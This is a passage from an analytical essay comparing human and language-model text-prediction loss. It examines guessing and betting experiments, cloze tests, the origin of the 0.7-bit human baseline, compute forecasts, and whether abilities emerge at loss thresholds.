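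The 11 permitted answers can have a similar effect. A player who was certain of the true token still had to give any other token at least 1 per cent, which makes it 1/99 as likely as the true one. If the test asked about all 50,000 tokens, the others would together have about 500 times the weight of the true token, and a player who was certain and right would score a loss of about nine bits. In practice the effect is much smaller because GPT-2 rarely samples such unlikely tokens, but the method still depends heavily on extreme odds.

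To check how much the limited answer options mattered, Shlegeris and colleagues also scored the models with their ratios rounded to the 11 options the players had. Rounding further, to five or three options, raised the models' perplexity a great deal but hardly changed the human result. So the models' advantage came partly from precise and extreme probabilities that the players did not give.

Some players also found the scoring hard to understand. Poor calibration should count against people when their loss is compared with a model's, because loss penalises badly chosen probabilities by definition. But poor calibration doesn't show that the players knew less about the text. The first experiment avoids this problem because people chose the most likely token without stating probabilities, and they did worse than models there too.

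The researchers recalculated the perplexities 100 times, each time leaving out a random half of the players. The human perplexity stayed above the models', so the result did not depend on a few weak players. It also held when they kept only the 84 prompts where the true token was a word. The human perplexity is still very uncertain, but the evidence that it exceeded that of small models is reasonably good, at least for people with little training.

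### Practice and exposure to text

A Go program is called superhuman if it beats people who have trained for years, but nobody has trained that long to guess tokens. Seven players in the first experiment each made over 500 guesses, which took roughly five hours, and scored between 26 and 32 per cent, around the average. This suggests that people are unlikely to improve quickly, but it is little evidence of how well a dedicated specialist could do. The researchers think some people might beat GPT-2 small or GPT-Neo-1.3B with enough practice, but that even the best would probably lose to much larger models. This seems plausible, but they have not tested it.

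Models have also read far more than any person. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) reports that an English-speaking child has experienced at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 15 trillion, 150,000 times as many. The difference matters for text such as "Elvis Presley was born in the city of". A reader who knows the fact can predict "Tupelo", but one who has forgotten it must spread probability over many cities.

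A transformer can also look up the exact wording of anything in its context, even thousands of words back, while a reader remembers only part of what they have read. Oh and Linzen cite experiments with repeated passages in which models gave the repeated words probabilities near one. People predicted those words less accurately, and their reading sped up less than it would have if they had remembered the passage word for word.

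The comparison can still show whether a person or a model predicts a given text better, but it would be an unfair test of how much each learns from the same amount of reading. A model can also have a lower loss than a person because it remembers more, without being better at reasoning.

### Predicting better and writing worse

GPT-2 predicts web text better than the people in these experiments, even though they write more coherently. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to spread probability over all the plausible ones.

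If a model puts 2 per cent of its probability on nonsense at every token, this adds only 0.029 bits per token to its loss, since −log2(0.98) = 0.029. But if the model generates a 500-token article by sampling from its own probabilities, about ten of the tokens will be nonsense, which can ruin the article.

People tend to predict small stylistic details poorly even when they write well. Suppose an author writes "that's" nine times in ten and "that is" otherwise. A reader who hasn't noticed this and gives each form a probability of one half has an excess loss of 0.53 bits per choice on average, but could still write well using either form. A model that predicts thousands of such details better than a person can have a lower average loss, even if it cannot keep a story consistent.

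The prediction task measures how well a model does what developers train base models to do, but it doesn't measure whether a person or a model would write a better article. It also matters for interpretability, the study of how models work internally. A model that predicts better than people must use regularities that people miss, and researchers may find those hard to recognise.

### Two weak claims about human perplexity

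Human-level language modelling can instead be defined by output quality, so that a model reaches it when readers can no longer tell its text from a person's. A widely repeated claim that people have a perplexity of 12 comes from a method of this kind. In a 2020 presentation on GPT-3, Steve Omohundro compared that figure with the model's 20.5, which made people look well ahead.

The figure of 12 comes from *Estimation of gap between current language models and human performance* (Shen, Oualil and colleagues, 2017). Shlegeris and colleagues describe the method. People rated sentences from 0 (clearly inhuman) to 3 (clearly human). Shen and colleagues divided the number of sentences rated 3 by the number rated 0, and fitted a cubic curve relating this ratio to the perplexity of the models that wrote the sentences. They then extended the curve far beyond the best model, a small LSTM, to the ratio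 for human writing.

The 12 is not a reliable estimate because it was extrapolated from a cubic curve, which can bend almost anywhere outside the range of its data. Even a reliable estimate would give the perplexity at which a model's sentences look human, which is different from the perplexity of people predicting text. Omohundro also compared GPT-3's perplexity of 20.5 on the Penn Treebank with an estimate of 12 for the One Billion Word benchmark. Shlegeris and colleagues consider this difference in datasets a minor problem compared with the extrapolation.

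OpenAI made the other claim, that people have a perplexity of about 1 to 2 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a single word from a long passage. GPT-3's perplexity was 3 without any worked examples. OpenAI gave no source for the human figure, and Shlegeris and colleagues suspect it was an educated guess based on how the dataset was made. The dataset's creators chose words that people could guess from the passage, so one would expect human perplexity to be low. The figure is of almost no use for estimating human perplexity on ordinary text, where many words cannot be guessed.

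### Why cloze tests do not give a human loss

Psychologists use a simpler method, the cloze test, to measure what people expect. Participants read the beginning of a sentence and supply the next word. Researchers treat the share of participants who give a word as its probability. In principle, they could take minus the logarithm of the share for each word that actually comes next and average these losses over a text.

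Samples are far too small for this. *Learning to vary* gives an example in which the context is "There are now rumblings that".

| Number of times given | Words |
|---|---|
| 6 | are |
| 4 | can |
| 3 | sound, shake |
| 2 | the, have, our, someone |
| 1 | appear, ca, cause, come, make, occur, people, say, suggest, tumble, we |

*Learning to vary* (2025) lists these 35 answers from a group of 39 people. A word given once has a share of 2.9 per cent, but its underlying probability could easily be from 0.1 to 15 per cent, which corresponds to a loss of about ten bits to under three. For words that nobody gave, the share is zero, so the loss would be infinite.

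Nair and Oh (*Clozing the Gap*, 2026) used datasets with about 40 to 90 answers per context. To avoid zero probabilities, they added 1 to each word's count and divided by the number of answers plus 200. With 40 answers, a word that nobody gave gets a probability of 1/240, or 7.9 bits, whether its true probability is one in 300 (8.2 bits) or one in 30,000 (14.9 bits). A word that all 40 people gave gets 41/240, or 2.5 bits, although its true loss is probably close to zero. The correction was meant for ranking words by how expected they are, and it works well enough for that, but the resulting average would not be a human loss. Oh and Linzen estimate that telling apart the probabilities of two unlikely words could take many millions of participants.

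Another problem is that the share of people who choose a word may differ from the probability they would give it. In the experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, words that more than 40 per cent of participants chose were correct over 95 per cent of the time. Treating 40 per cent as the group's confidence would make the group look badly underconfident, even if every member had been nearly certain.

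Sample size also affects claims that models capture human expectations better than people's own answers do. People read predictable words faster, so researchers test a set of probabilities by how well it accounts for reading times. Nair and Oh found that GPT-2's probabilities did better than cloze probabilities on four of six reading measures. GPT-2 lost this advantage when they re-estimated its probabilities using only as many words sampled from it as there were human answers. Its advantage had depended partly on its finer probabilities, so larger cloze samples might also predict reading times better than current ones do.

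### Whether stronger models become less like readers

Up to a point, models that predict text better also predict reading times better. Oh and Linzen describe how this trend reversed in studies from about 2022, when researchers began testing larger transformers. In *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, GPT-2 small predicted reading times substantially better than simple word-sequence models and the larger GPT-J and GPT-3. The larger models predict many words better than readers do, especially proper names.

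The strength of this evidence depends on what "human expectations" means. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, compared people's answers with the predictions of Pythia, a family of open models, on 3,085 sentence openings with at least 100 answers each. Between 14 million and 2.8 billion parameters, larger models generally matched the ranking of human answers better. The match was still far from close, since the best model assigned a probability of only about 0.25 to words that three in four people gave.

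These results may be compatible, because a cloze test and ordinary reading need not involve the same kind of prediction. A participant in a cloze test has time to think about meaning, whereas reading speed may depend more on which words usually occur together. Jacobs and Grobol found that larger Pythia models relied less on short word sequences. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) also links reading times to short sequences. However, *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) reports that models with similar correlations to human cloze answers still differ in important ways from people and from each other.

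Oh and Linzen attribute the drift to the models' superior memory, and cite studies in which limiting the models' access to earlier words improved the match with readers. But *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) found that a memory limit helped a model learn language and made it worse at predicting reading times.

The mismatch is largest for garden-path sentences, which lead readers into a wrong interpretation. In "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion", most readers first assume that the hiker came across a dog, and have to reconsider at "was". *What human reading reveals about AI prediction capabilities*, a US National Science Foundation summary of research it funded, reports that people spent an extra 584 milliseconds rereading after the confusing part of such sentences. The largest increase any model predicted was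 29 milliseconds.

The gap could mean that rereading involves more than surprise at an unexpected word, or that models give those words too much probability. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, tested the second possibility by training GPT-2 further on human reading times for garden-path sentences. The adjusted models captured the slowdown on garden-path sentences they had not trained on. They also predicted reading times for ordinary text better and kept their general language abilities. The same kind of network can therefore produce expectations closer to a reader's, but training it only to lower its loss on text does not reliably produce them.

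## Where the figure of 0.7 bits comes from, and how uncertain it is

Most measurements of human prediction loss are above 1.2 bits per character, yet *The Scaling Hypothesis* says that people can get close to 0.7. The essay gives no calculation for the figure. Branwen explained it about a year later, when a reader asked.

### From the essay to a comment thread

In July 2021 Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, summarised the essay in issue 156 of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research on AI safety. He gave the human baseline as 0.7 bits, "with lots of uncertainty on that figure". A reader asked in the comments where the figure came from. The essay links to a list of published estimates that does not include 0.7. The reader called the uncertainty vast and thought it very plausible that GPT-3 already predicted text better than people.

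Branwen replied that he had rounded the published range down. He cited Shannon's lower bound of 0.6 bits and Grassberger's estimate of 0.8 in *Data Compression and Entropy Estimates by Non-sequential Recursive Pair Substitution*. He also mentioned upper bounds as low as 1.3, and simple, fast algorithms that need about 2 bits. From these he settled on 0.7 for human performance. He suspected the best people could do better, and said 0.6 would not shock him.

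### The case for rounding down

Branwen had better reasons for his figure than the word "rounding" suggests. He argued that the experiments underestimate how well people can predict text. A model is trained on billions of tokens and corrected after each one, while the human subjects had at most a few hours of practice and no training in estimating probabilities.

The choice of text may also favour models. Researchers mostly used formal prose from a few genres and periods, with little slang. They did not test people on logical riddles, complicated chains of cause and effect, or Winograd schemas (sentences where only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to). People should have their greatest advantage on such texts. Branwen pointed to image recognition, where models that matched people on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, did worse on other pictures. He also compared the literature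 to psychology and medicine, where he would halve a published effect to get a realistic one.

The lack of practice is a good reason to expect that people could beat their measured scores. The arguments about the choice of text are weaker support for 0.7, because changing the text changes what is being estimated. If riddles made up 1 per cent of a collection and people did a full bit per character better on them than on the rest, including them would lower the human average by only 0.01 bits per character. A collection made mostly of riddles could lower it much more, but the result would not be comparable with GPT-3's loss on web text. Adding more genres might even raise human loss, since Shannon found literary prose comparatively easy to predict.

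The comparison with psychology also seems doubtful. Published effects in psychology tend to be too large partly because journals prefer striking results, and no similar bias towards high human losses is known. Ren and colleagues found that small samples like Shannon's tend to make the upper bounds slightly too low.

### Which numbers describe people

The numbers behind the 0.7 measure different things, and several involve no human subjects.

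| Estimate | Bits per character | How the researchers got it | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon, lower bound | 0.6 | One person's guesses | Lower limit on source entropy with 100 letters of context |
| Shannon, upper bound | 1.3 | The same guesses | Upper limit on source entropy; also the loss of a predictor that copies her rankings |
| Grassberger | 0.8 | Extrapolation from compressed books | Source entropy |
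| Cover and King | 1.3 | Bets | Human loss |
| Moradi and colleagues | 1.62–2.28 | Guesses by eight people | Upper limit on source entropy, from each person's guesses |
| Teahan and Cleary | 1.46 | A compression program | The program's loss |

The two estimates for the text, 0.6 and 0.8 bits per character, average 0.7. No betting strategy can average a loss below the source entropy in the long run, by a theorem given in Debowski (2018). If the text's entropy were 0.8, rounding it down to 0.7 would therefore give a score that people could not reach.

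Shannon's figure of 0.6 bits per character would equal his subject's own loss only if the possible next letters were always equally likely and she knew how many there were. In English, some letters are plainly more likely than others.

Mahoney's simulations also suggest that a loss of 0.7 would be unusual. It is only 14 per cent of the way from Shannon's lower bound to his upper one, or 3 per cent with Mahoney's smoothed bounds of 0.68 and 1.43. The losses of Mahoney's programs were 63 to 91 per cent of the way from lower bound to upper. Good human guessers may well score lower than the programs, but 3 to 14 per cent is far below anything he observed. To reach 0.7, a person would probably have to rank the letters better than Shannon's subject did and also judge their odds well.

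The experiments might understate people's ability because Shannon's subject saw only 100 letters of context. Scheibner and colleagues found that model losses kept falling as the context grew well beyond that length. But the people who bet on the Jefferson passage could consult the earlier part of the book, and the best of them still scored 1.29 bits per character.

### The extrapolation behind the 0.8

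Grassberger used 148 million characters of text from Project Gutenberg, mostly novels from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. His program found the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols, replaced it everywhere with a new symbol, and repeated the process. The first pair it replaced was "e" followed by a space. After 92 replacements, the phrase "of the" had become a single symbol, and later symbols stood for strings as long as "would have been".

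He then calculated how uncertain each symbol was given the one before it, and converted the result to the original characters. After 6,000 replacements, this came to about 1.8 bits per character. By that stage many pairs were too rare to count reliably, so he fitted a curve to the estimates from a simplified 46-character version of the text:

estimate = 0.7 + 4.99 / (i + 34)^0.1745

where i is the number of replacements. The curve gives 1.79 bits at 6,000 replacements. It does not reach 1.3 until about 190,000, or 0.8 until about 5 billion. More than a bit of the fall from 1.8 to 0.7 therefore lies beyond his data, and he warns readers not to take the fit too seriously.

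The paper's abstract gives the entropy as about 0.8 bits per character, while the body gives 0.7 ± 0.2. Branwen used 0.8. The 0.7 happens to match his human baseline, but it is an estimate of the text's entropy, not of human performance. It looks fairly reasonable for old books, since LLaMA 7B later scored 0.84 on *Legends of Texas*. It is probably too high for web pages, because Llama 2 70B got down to 0.527.

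### Do cautious bets mean a lower human loss?

Mahoney points out that bettors are too cautious, which lowers the estimate of source entropy. Whether this also lowers the estimate of human loss depends on what "human loss" means.

Suppose a bettor scores 1.30 bits per character on a text with a source entropy of 0.80. Of the 0.50 excess, 0.15 comes from overly cautious stakes and 0.35 from patterns and facts she does not know. Her loss is the full 1.30, and researchers should subtract the 0.50 only if they want to estimate the source entropy. If practice corrected her overly cautious stakes but taught her nothing else, her loss would fall to 1.15.

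Poor betting is therefore evidence that the source entropy is lower, and perhaps that trained people would have a lower loss, but not that ordinary people already predict better than they score. A model's score is not adjusted for poor betting either. Researchers could correct the bettor's odds afterwards, for example by checking how often the letters she gave 90 per cent actually came up, but the corrected score would then measure the bettor and the researchers' program together.

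How much people would gain from practice is unknown. In the token-guessing experiment by Shlegeris and colleagues, the most practised players did no better than average, but they guessed tokens without giving odds.

### What "indistinguishable from a human" requires

*The Scaling Hypothesis* describes a model with a loss below 0.7 bits per character that predicts every string as well as the reader could. The essay suggests that no one could deny that such a model understands, and adds that it could replace people in any text-writing job. The meaning of this claim depends on the human baseline.

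If the baseline is the average person, passing it shows very little. Mahoney treated predicting text as well as a human as equivalent to solving artificial intelligence, then noted that a 1996 model had reached 1.22 bits per character, which left it unclear whether somebody had already solved it. The text was different, but against a baseline of about 1.3, that score would have suggested human-level prediction before the transformer existed, though few people would say the 1996 model could do a writer's job.

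Judging whether a model could replace writers requires at least comparing it with trained experts who have time and reference books, as professionals do. The model would also have to match them on each kind of text, because an average can hide serious failures. If its loss is 0.1 bits per character lower than the experts' on 99 per cent of a collection but 5 bits higher on the rest, its average loss is still 0.049 bits lower. That last 1 per cent might contain all the proofs or all the legal arguments.

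Producing text that nobody could distinguish from human text is a stricter requirement, and the right baseline for it is the source entropy. A model's loss equals the source entropy only if its probabilities match the true ones, and then the text it generates has the same statistics as human text. Matching a person's prediction loss is not enough, because people's loss is also above the source entropy.

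Suppose a judge knows both the true probabilities of human text and the model's, and uses them to decide whether a human or the model wrote a passage. If a human wrote it, each character provides, on average, as many bits of evidence as the model's excess loss, meaning its loss above the entropy of human text. Even an excess of 0.01 bits per character adds up to 10 bits over 1,000 characters, or odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the human author. No real judge knows these probabilities, so a model can fool ordinary readers with a much larger excess.

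GPT-3 reasoned worse than people. Concluding from this that human loss must be lower than GPT-3's assumes that equal loss means equal understanding, so the argument cannot also serve as evidence for that assumption.

### How the baseline changes the compute forecast

Branwen's estimate of the computing power needed to match people is extremely sensitive to the human baseline. In his formula, loss is proportional to computing power raised to the exponent −0.048. If GPT-3's loss is r times the human loss, matching people takes r^(1/0.048) ≈ r^20.8 times GPT-3's computing power. The table uses his estimate that GPT-3 cost about $5 million to train and the trend he cited, that the computing power of the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months.

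| GPT-3's loss relative to human loss | Computing power needed, relative to GPT-3's | Years on the 2020 trend | Cost at 2020 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.9 million times | 5.9 | $9 trillion |
| 1.5 times | 4,700 times | 3.5 | $23 billion |
| 1.25 times | 100 times | 1.9 | $520 million |
| 1.1 times | 7 times | 0.8 | $36 million |
| Equal | No increase | 0 | – |

His own figure was 2.2 million, because he rounded the human loss to 0.86. He put the cost at around $10 trillion in 2020 and calculated that it would drop to $1 billion by 2038 if the cost of a given level of performance halved every 16 months. With a ratio of 1.25, the cost would already have been below $1 billion in 2020.

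The factor of two is itself a guess from sparse benchmarks, which report perplexity. On LAMBADA, a few worked examples brought GPT-3's perplexity down to 1.92, which is already within OpenAI's unsourced human range. Halving perplexity subtracts 0.69 nats from the loss rather than halving it. If GPT-3 had twice the human perplexity per token, its loss of 1.73 would imply a human loss of 1.04, and the computing power needed to reach it would be about 42,000 times GPT-3's. Reading "twice" as a ratio of perplexities cuts the estimate of computing power by a factor of about 50.

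The essay's two human baselines also contradict each other. At four to five characters per token, 0.86 nats per token is only 0.25 to 0.31 bits per character, less than half of 0.7. Equally, 0.7 bits per character is 1.9 to 2.4 nats per token, which is worse than GPT-3's 1.73. GPT-3 is therefore already past human level by the 0.7-bit baseline, but would need millions of times more computing power to reach the 0.86-nat baseline. The conversion is rough because the figures come from different texts, but that is unlikely to account for such a large gap.

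The essay's gap of "more than 0.4" bits also doesn't come from a measurement of GPT-3. According to a footnote, the losses per character in that passage are illustrative and come from Branwen's experience training small networks that predict single characters.

His formula also has no irreducible term, so it allows enough computing power to reach any human baseline above zero. The formula by Hoffmann and colleagues has a floor of 1.69 nats per token. It gives Gopher, a somewhat larger model than GPT-3, a loss of 1.99, or 1.18 times the floor. If GPT-3's loss was a similar multiple of the floor, no amount of computing power would reduce it by a factor of 1.25, let alone 2. The two formulas describe different text and tokenizers, so the limit of 1.18 does not apply exactly to GPT-3. Still, a human loss of 0.86 nats per token would be about half the estimated floor, which no predictor could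 achieve if the floor is even roughly the source entropy.

### A range for each baseline

The ranges below are judgements from small and uneven samples. The human ranges refer mainly to literary and newspaper prose in 27 symbols.

| Baseline | Bits per character | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Average people | 1.4–1.9 | Twelve bettors averaged 1.59 with aids; online guessers reach about 1.4 if they judge their odds well |
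| Trained experts with time and reference books | 0.9–1.3 | The best bettors scored 1.26 to 1.29; Mahoney's method gives 1.0 to 1.1 for Shannon's subject |
| Source entropy | Above 0 and at most about 0.84 for one book of folklore, or 0.53 for web pages | Model losses, assuming little of the test text leaked into training |

The lower end of the expert range assumes that a trained person's loss would be about 40 per cent of the way between Shannon's bounds, which is better than any of Mahoney's programs achieved. An exceptional expert could conceivably reach 0.7 bits per character on easy text, but that figure is almost certainly too low as a baseline for people in general. As an estimate of source entropy, it is plausible for some books but too high for ordinary web pages.

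A better experiment would use unpublished text from several genres and score riddles and reasoning problems separately so that they do not distort the average. Experts would practise for weeks with feedback on their odds and earn more for a lower loss. Models would then predict the same passages with the same context.

The main obstacle to a precise estimate is the amount of text it requires. Treating the shares in Shannon's guess counts as probabilities gives a standard deviation of about 1.9 bits for the loss on a single letter. Over 75 letters, the standard error is 0.22 bits per character, which is most of the distance between 1.29 and 1.59. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 1,400 letters, and more in practice because the losses on neighbouring letters are correlated. The people who bet on the Jefferson passage spent about four minutes on each letter, so at their pace each expert would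 need nearly 100 hours to get through 1,400 letters.

Another version would take less of the experts' time. It would show them a model's odds and let them change only those they disagree with, so most letters would need no attention. If the changes lowered the loss on new text, the experts would have knowledge that the model lacked. If skilled and well-paid experts could not lower it, their own loss would very probably be no lower than the model's, since anyone with better odds could replace the model's with their own.

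## Why a small fall in loss can carry a large gain in capability

Branwen's other claim, that the last bits are the deepest, does not depend on a human baseline. He supports it by describing the order in which a model learns. With no knowledge of text, a predictor needs 8 bits per character. Learning letter frequencies brings the loss to about 5 bits, learning a vocabulary to 3 or 4, and learning which words occur together to just under 3. Sentences start to make sense at around 2 bits. The model must learn to keep pronouns consistent, argue coherently and reason about causes as the loss falls further. The numbers are illustrative, but the order is plausible, and Scheibner and colleagues found that their model learned long-range structure last.

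The order alone does not explain why the late savings should matter so much. Several separate arguments try to.

### Rare choices in a long average

Branwen's example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that ignores the name gives "he" and "she" equal probability and loses one bit on the choice. A model that understands pronouns avoids that loss, which averages 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters.

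Such choices are much rarer in most text. If one comes up every 2,000 characters, roughly once a page, the saving is 0.0005 bits per character. That is a quarter of the standard deviation that Huang and colleagues found between samples of 131 million characters, so a comparison of two models tested on different samples could easily miss it. Branwen expects even smaller savings, below a ten-thousandth of a bit, from avoiding contradictions such as someone who is alive in one sentence and dead ten sentences later.

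Measurements on real models show that loss is spread unevenly across tokens. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, recorded the loss of several Pythia models on each of about 10 million tokens. Losses near zero were by far the most common but added little to the mean, which came mostly from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits each. Many of those tokens were probably new names or numbers that reasoning could not have predicted.

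Average loss counts every character equally, whatever its importance. Branwen compares this with human decisions. Nearly everyone can pick up a mug or climb stairs, and people differ mainly in rare choices, where one bad decision among millions can put someone in prison.

This shows that a valuable ability can have a tiny effect on loss, but not that a model will acquire it. Training rewards a model only for lowering its loss, so an ability that lowers it by only 0.0005 bits per character provides a very weak signal. Branwen himself considers in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that learning such subtle things might take more text than exists. He dismisses this doubt because of what GPT-3 could do, which is evidence from the model's behaviour rather than from the arithmetic of loss.

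### Errors over a long task

As a model gets better at a particular choice, further improvements reduce its loss by less. Raising the probability it gives the right pronoun from 50 to 90 per cent lowers the loss on that word by 0.85 bits. Going from 90 to 99 per cent lowers it by another 0.14 bits, and going from 99 to 99.9 per cent by only 0.013. But in a task with many steps, these later improvements can determine whether the model succeeds.

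| Chance of getting each step right | Loss per step (bits) | Chance of completing 20 steps | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.152 | 12% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 0.014 | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 98% | 90% |

The chance of completing a task is 2 to the power of minus the total loss in bits. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time has a loss of 0.152 bits per step, or 3.04 bits over 20 steps, so its chance of completing a 20-step task is 2^−3.04, or 0.12. If each step takes 50 characters, raising the accuracy per step to 99 per cent lowers the loss by less than 0.003 bits per character, but the model completes nearly seven times as many 20-step tasks.

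The table assumes that errors are independent, that one error ruins the task, and that the model picks each step at random according to its own probabilities. Real tasks can break all of these assumptions. A model that gives the right step a probability of 90 per cent every time, and always takes its most likely option, would never fail. A model that did nine tasks in ten perfectly and got every step of the tenth wrong would also average 90 per cent per step, but it would complete 90 per cent of tasks instead of 12 per cent. And a model that notices its mistakes can go back and fix them.

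A model can also do worse than the table suggests. Testers measure loss on text that people wrote, so the model always predicts the next step from a correct beginning. When it generates its own text, it may have to continue from its own mistake, which could make another mistake more likely. Compounding is a good reason to expect large gains on long tasks, but we can't calculate the size of those gains from loss alone.

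### Scores that stay at chance until the loss is low enough

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared loss with test scores in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, testing them about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 other models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens each. All the models had the same tokenizer and nearly the same design, and were trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text.

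On eight of the researchers' twelve tests, including trivia questions and reading comprehension, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects), its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K (mathematical word problems). On these, the three large models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then improved gradually. The 28 smaller models remained close to chance throughout.

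At the same loss, models of different sizes had about the same scores. Du and colleagues therefore call an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. Because loss falls smoothly as models grow, a threshold in loss also produces a threshold in size. With a fixed amount of training text, the ability appears at

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

where N is the number of parameters, η is the threshold loss, L∞ is the irreducible loss, and N₀ and α come from the fitted scaling law.

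The 2.2 threshold applies only to models with this tokenizer and training text. The paper's formulas use natural logarithms, so the value is presumably in nats per token, equal to about 3.2 bits per token. Du and colleagues found the threshold after the fact and say nothing guarantees further thresholds at larger scales.

### Are the jumps an effect of the scoring?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo gave a different explanation for sudden abilities in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), arguing that many of the jumps come from the researcher's choice of score.

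Suppose a test asks a model for sums with five-digit answers and gives a point only if all five digits are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time scores 3 per cent. At 70 per cent per digit it scores 17 per cent, and at 90 per cent it scores 59 per cent. The score rises slowly and then quickly, although accuracy per digit rises steadily. Quanta Magazine reports that when three researchers gave partial credit for correct digits, the ability to add improved gradually with model size.

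Du and colleagues checked whether scoring by accuracy could explain their threshold. They rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability the model gave to the correct option, which can rise gradually. Like accuracy, this probability stayed at chance level when loss was above about 2.2 and improved when loss was lower.

They also used the Brier score, one of the smooth measures chosen by Schaeffer and colleagues. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that this was not progress on the questions. A model that always answers "A" with full confidence scores 1.5 on four-option questions, and one that gives every option 25 per cent scores 0.75. The second score is much better, but neither model has any information about the answers. Only a score below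 0.75 shows that a model can distinguish right options from wrong ones.

A similar problem affects the loss on correct answers, which Xia and colleagues found to improve smoothly. If a model doubles the probability of the right answer from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, its loss on that answer falls by one bit. But if it also doubles the probability of every wrong answer, it is no better at picking the right one.

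These checks make a scoring effect unlikely for the two exam tests. Du and colleagues did not report the same check for the word problems, where a point requires the exact final answer after several steps of working, so the threshold there could still come from compounding over those steps. The multiple-choice format might also hold models back, since a model may be able to produce the right answer before it can match that answer to its letter. But the format is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the reading comprehension test used a similar one and its scores rose from the start.

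Several later works accept that some jumps may be real. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some discontinuities could be real. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes models that differ only in their random starting values but split into two groups, one with the ability and one without. Averaging over many such models would give a gradual curve even though each model had changed suddenly.

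For someone using a model, the dispute matters less than it seems. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Schaeffer and colleagues did not tell researchers to stop using all-or-nothing scores. An accountant needs the whole sum to be right, so the rise from 3 to 59 per cent is a large gain in usefulness even if the underlying probabilities changed smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues challenge the claim that such gains are unpredictable more than the claim that they are large.

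### Sudden skills under a smooth curve

Loss can also fall smoothly while individual abilities arrive suddenly. Michaud and colleagues assume that prediction depends on many separate skills, which they call quanta, such as retrieving a fact or carrying out a calculation. A model either has a given skill or lacks it, and models learn the most frequently used skills first.

Suppose the share of tokens that need skill number k is proportional to k^−(α+1). Every skill the model lacks adds the same extra loss on the tokens that need it. Adding up these costs for all skills after the first n gives

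loss ≈ a + c × n^−α

where a is the loss with every skill learned, and c is a constant. This has the same form as a scaling law if the number of skills grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

The researchers tested the idea on an artificial dataset of 500 tasks whose frequencies followed such a power law. In each task, a small network had to say whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd number of ones. The loss on each task stayed flat for a while and then dropped quickly, at a different time for each task, while the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly.

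The Pythia models' mean loss fell with size roughly as a power law with an exponent of 0.083. If α has that value, each 10 per cent fall in the loss above a requires 3.6 times as many skills, since (1/0.9)^(1/0.083) is about 3.6. Halving the loss above a requires more than 4,000 times as many. A model would then learn nearly all its skills during the last part of the fall, which is a precise version of Branwen's claim. But the number of skills is a poor measure of ability, because the rarest skills may be single obscure facts.

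The theory also fits real language only loosely. The largest Pythia model did not follow the trend, so Michaud and colleagues left it out when they measured the exponent. On some tokens the loss fell at one model size, as the theory predicts, but on most it fell at several sizes. The researchers suggest that tokens of the second kind depend on several skills at once. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, since any gradual curve could be the sum of enough small jumps.

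Other researchers question the order of learning. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts well how fast loss falls with model size, but usually underestimates how fast it falls during training. The paper proposes instead that skills are learned in sequence, like falling dominoes, with one starting as another finishes. The evidence that averages hide sudden changes seems stronger than the evidence for any particular order. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs hidden by the mean.

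### How long a machine can pass as human

A different argument links loss to how much text a model can write before a judge identifies it as a machine. A perfect judge, who knows the probabilities of both the human and the model, gets about d bits of evidence from each character of human text, where d is the model's excess loss. The rate is nearly the same for machine text if the model's probabilities are close to the true ones. Starting from even odds, the judge needs log2(20), or about 4.3 bits, to reach odds of 20 to 1 that a machine wrote the text, so she has to read about 4.3/d characters.

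| Excess loss (bits per character) | Characters a perfect judge needs | Characters a judge ten times slower needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43 | 430 |
| 0.05 | 86 | 860 |
| 0.01 | 430 | 4,300 |
| 0.002 | 2,200 | 22,000 |
| 0.001 | 4,300 | 43,000 |

Halving a model's excess loss over the source entropy always doubles the length of text it can write convincingly. Going from an excess of 0.1 bits per character to 0.05 takes a fall of 0.05 bits, but going from 0.002 to 0.001 takes a fall only a fiftieth as large. Near the source entropy, a fall in loss too small to notice on a chart could therefore extend the model's convincing text from a page to a chapter.

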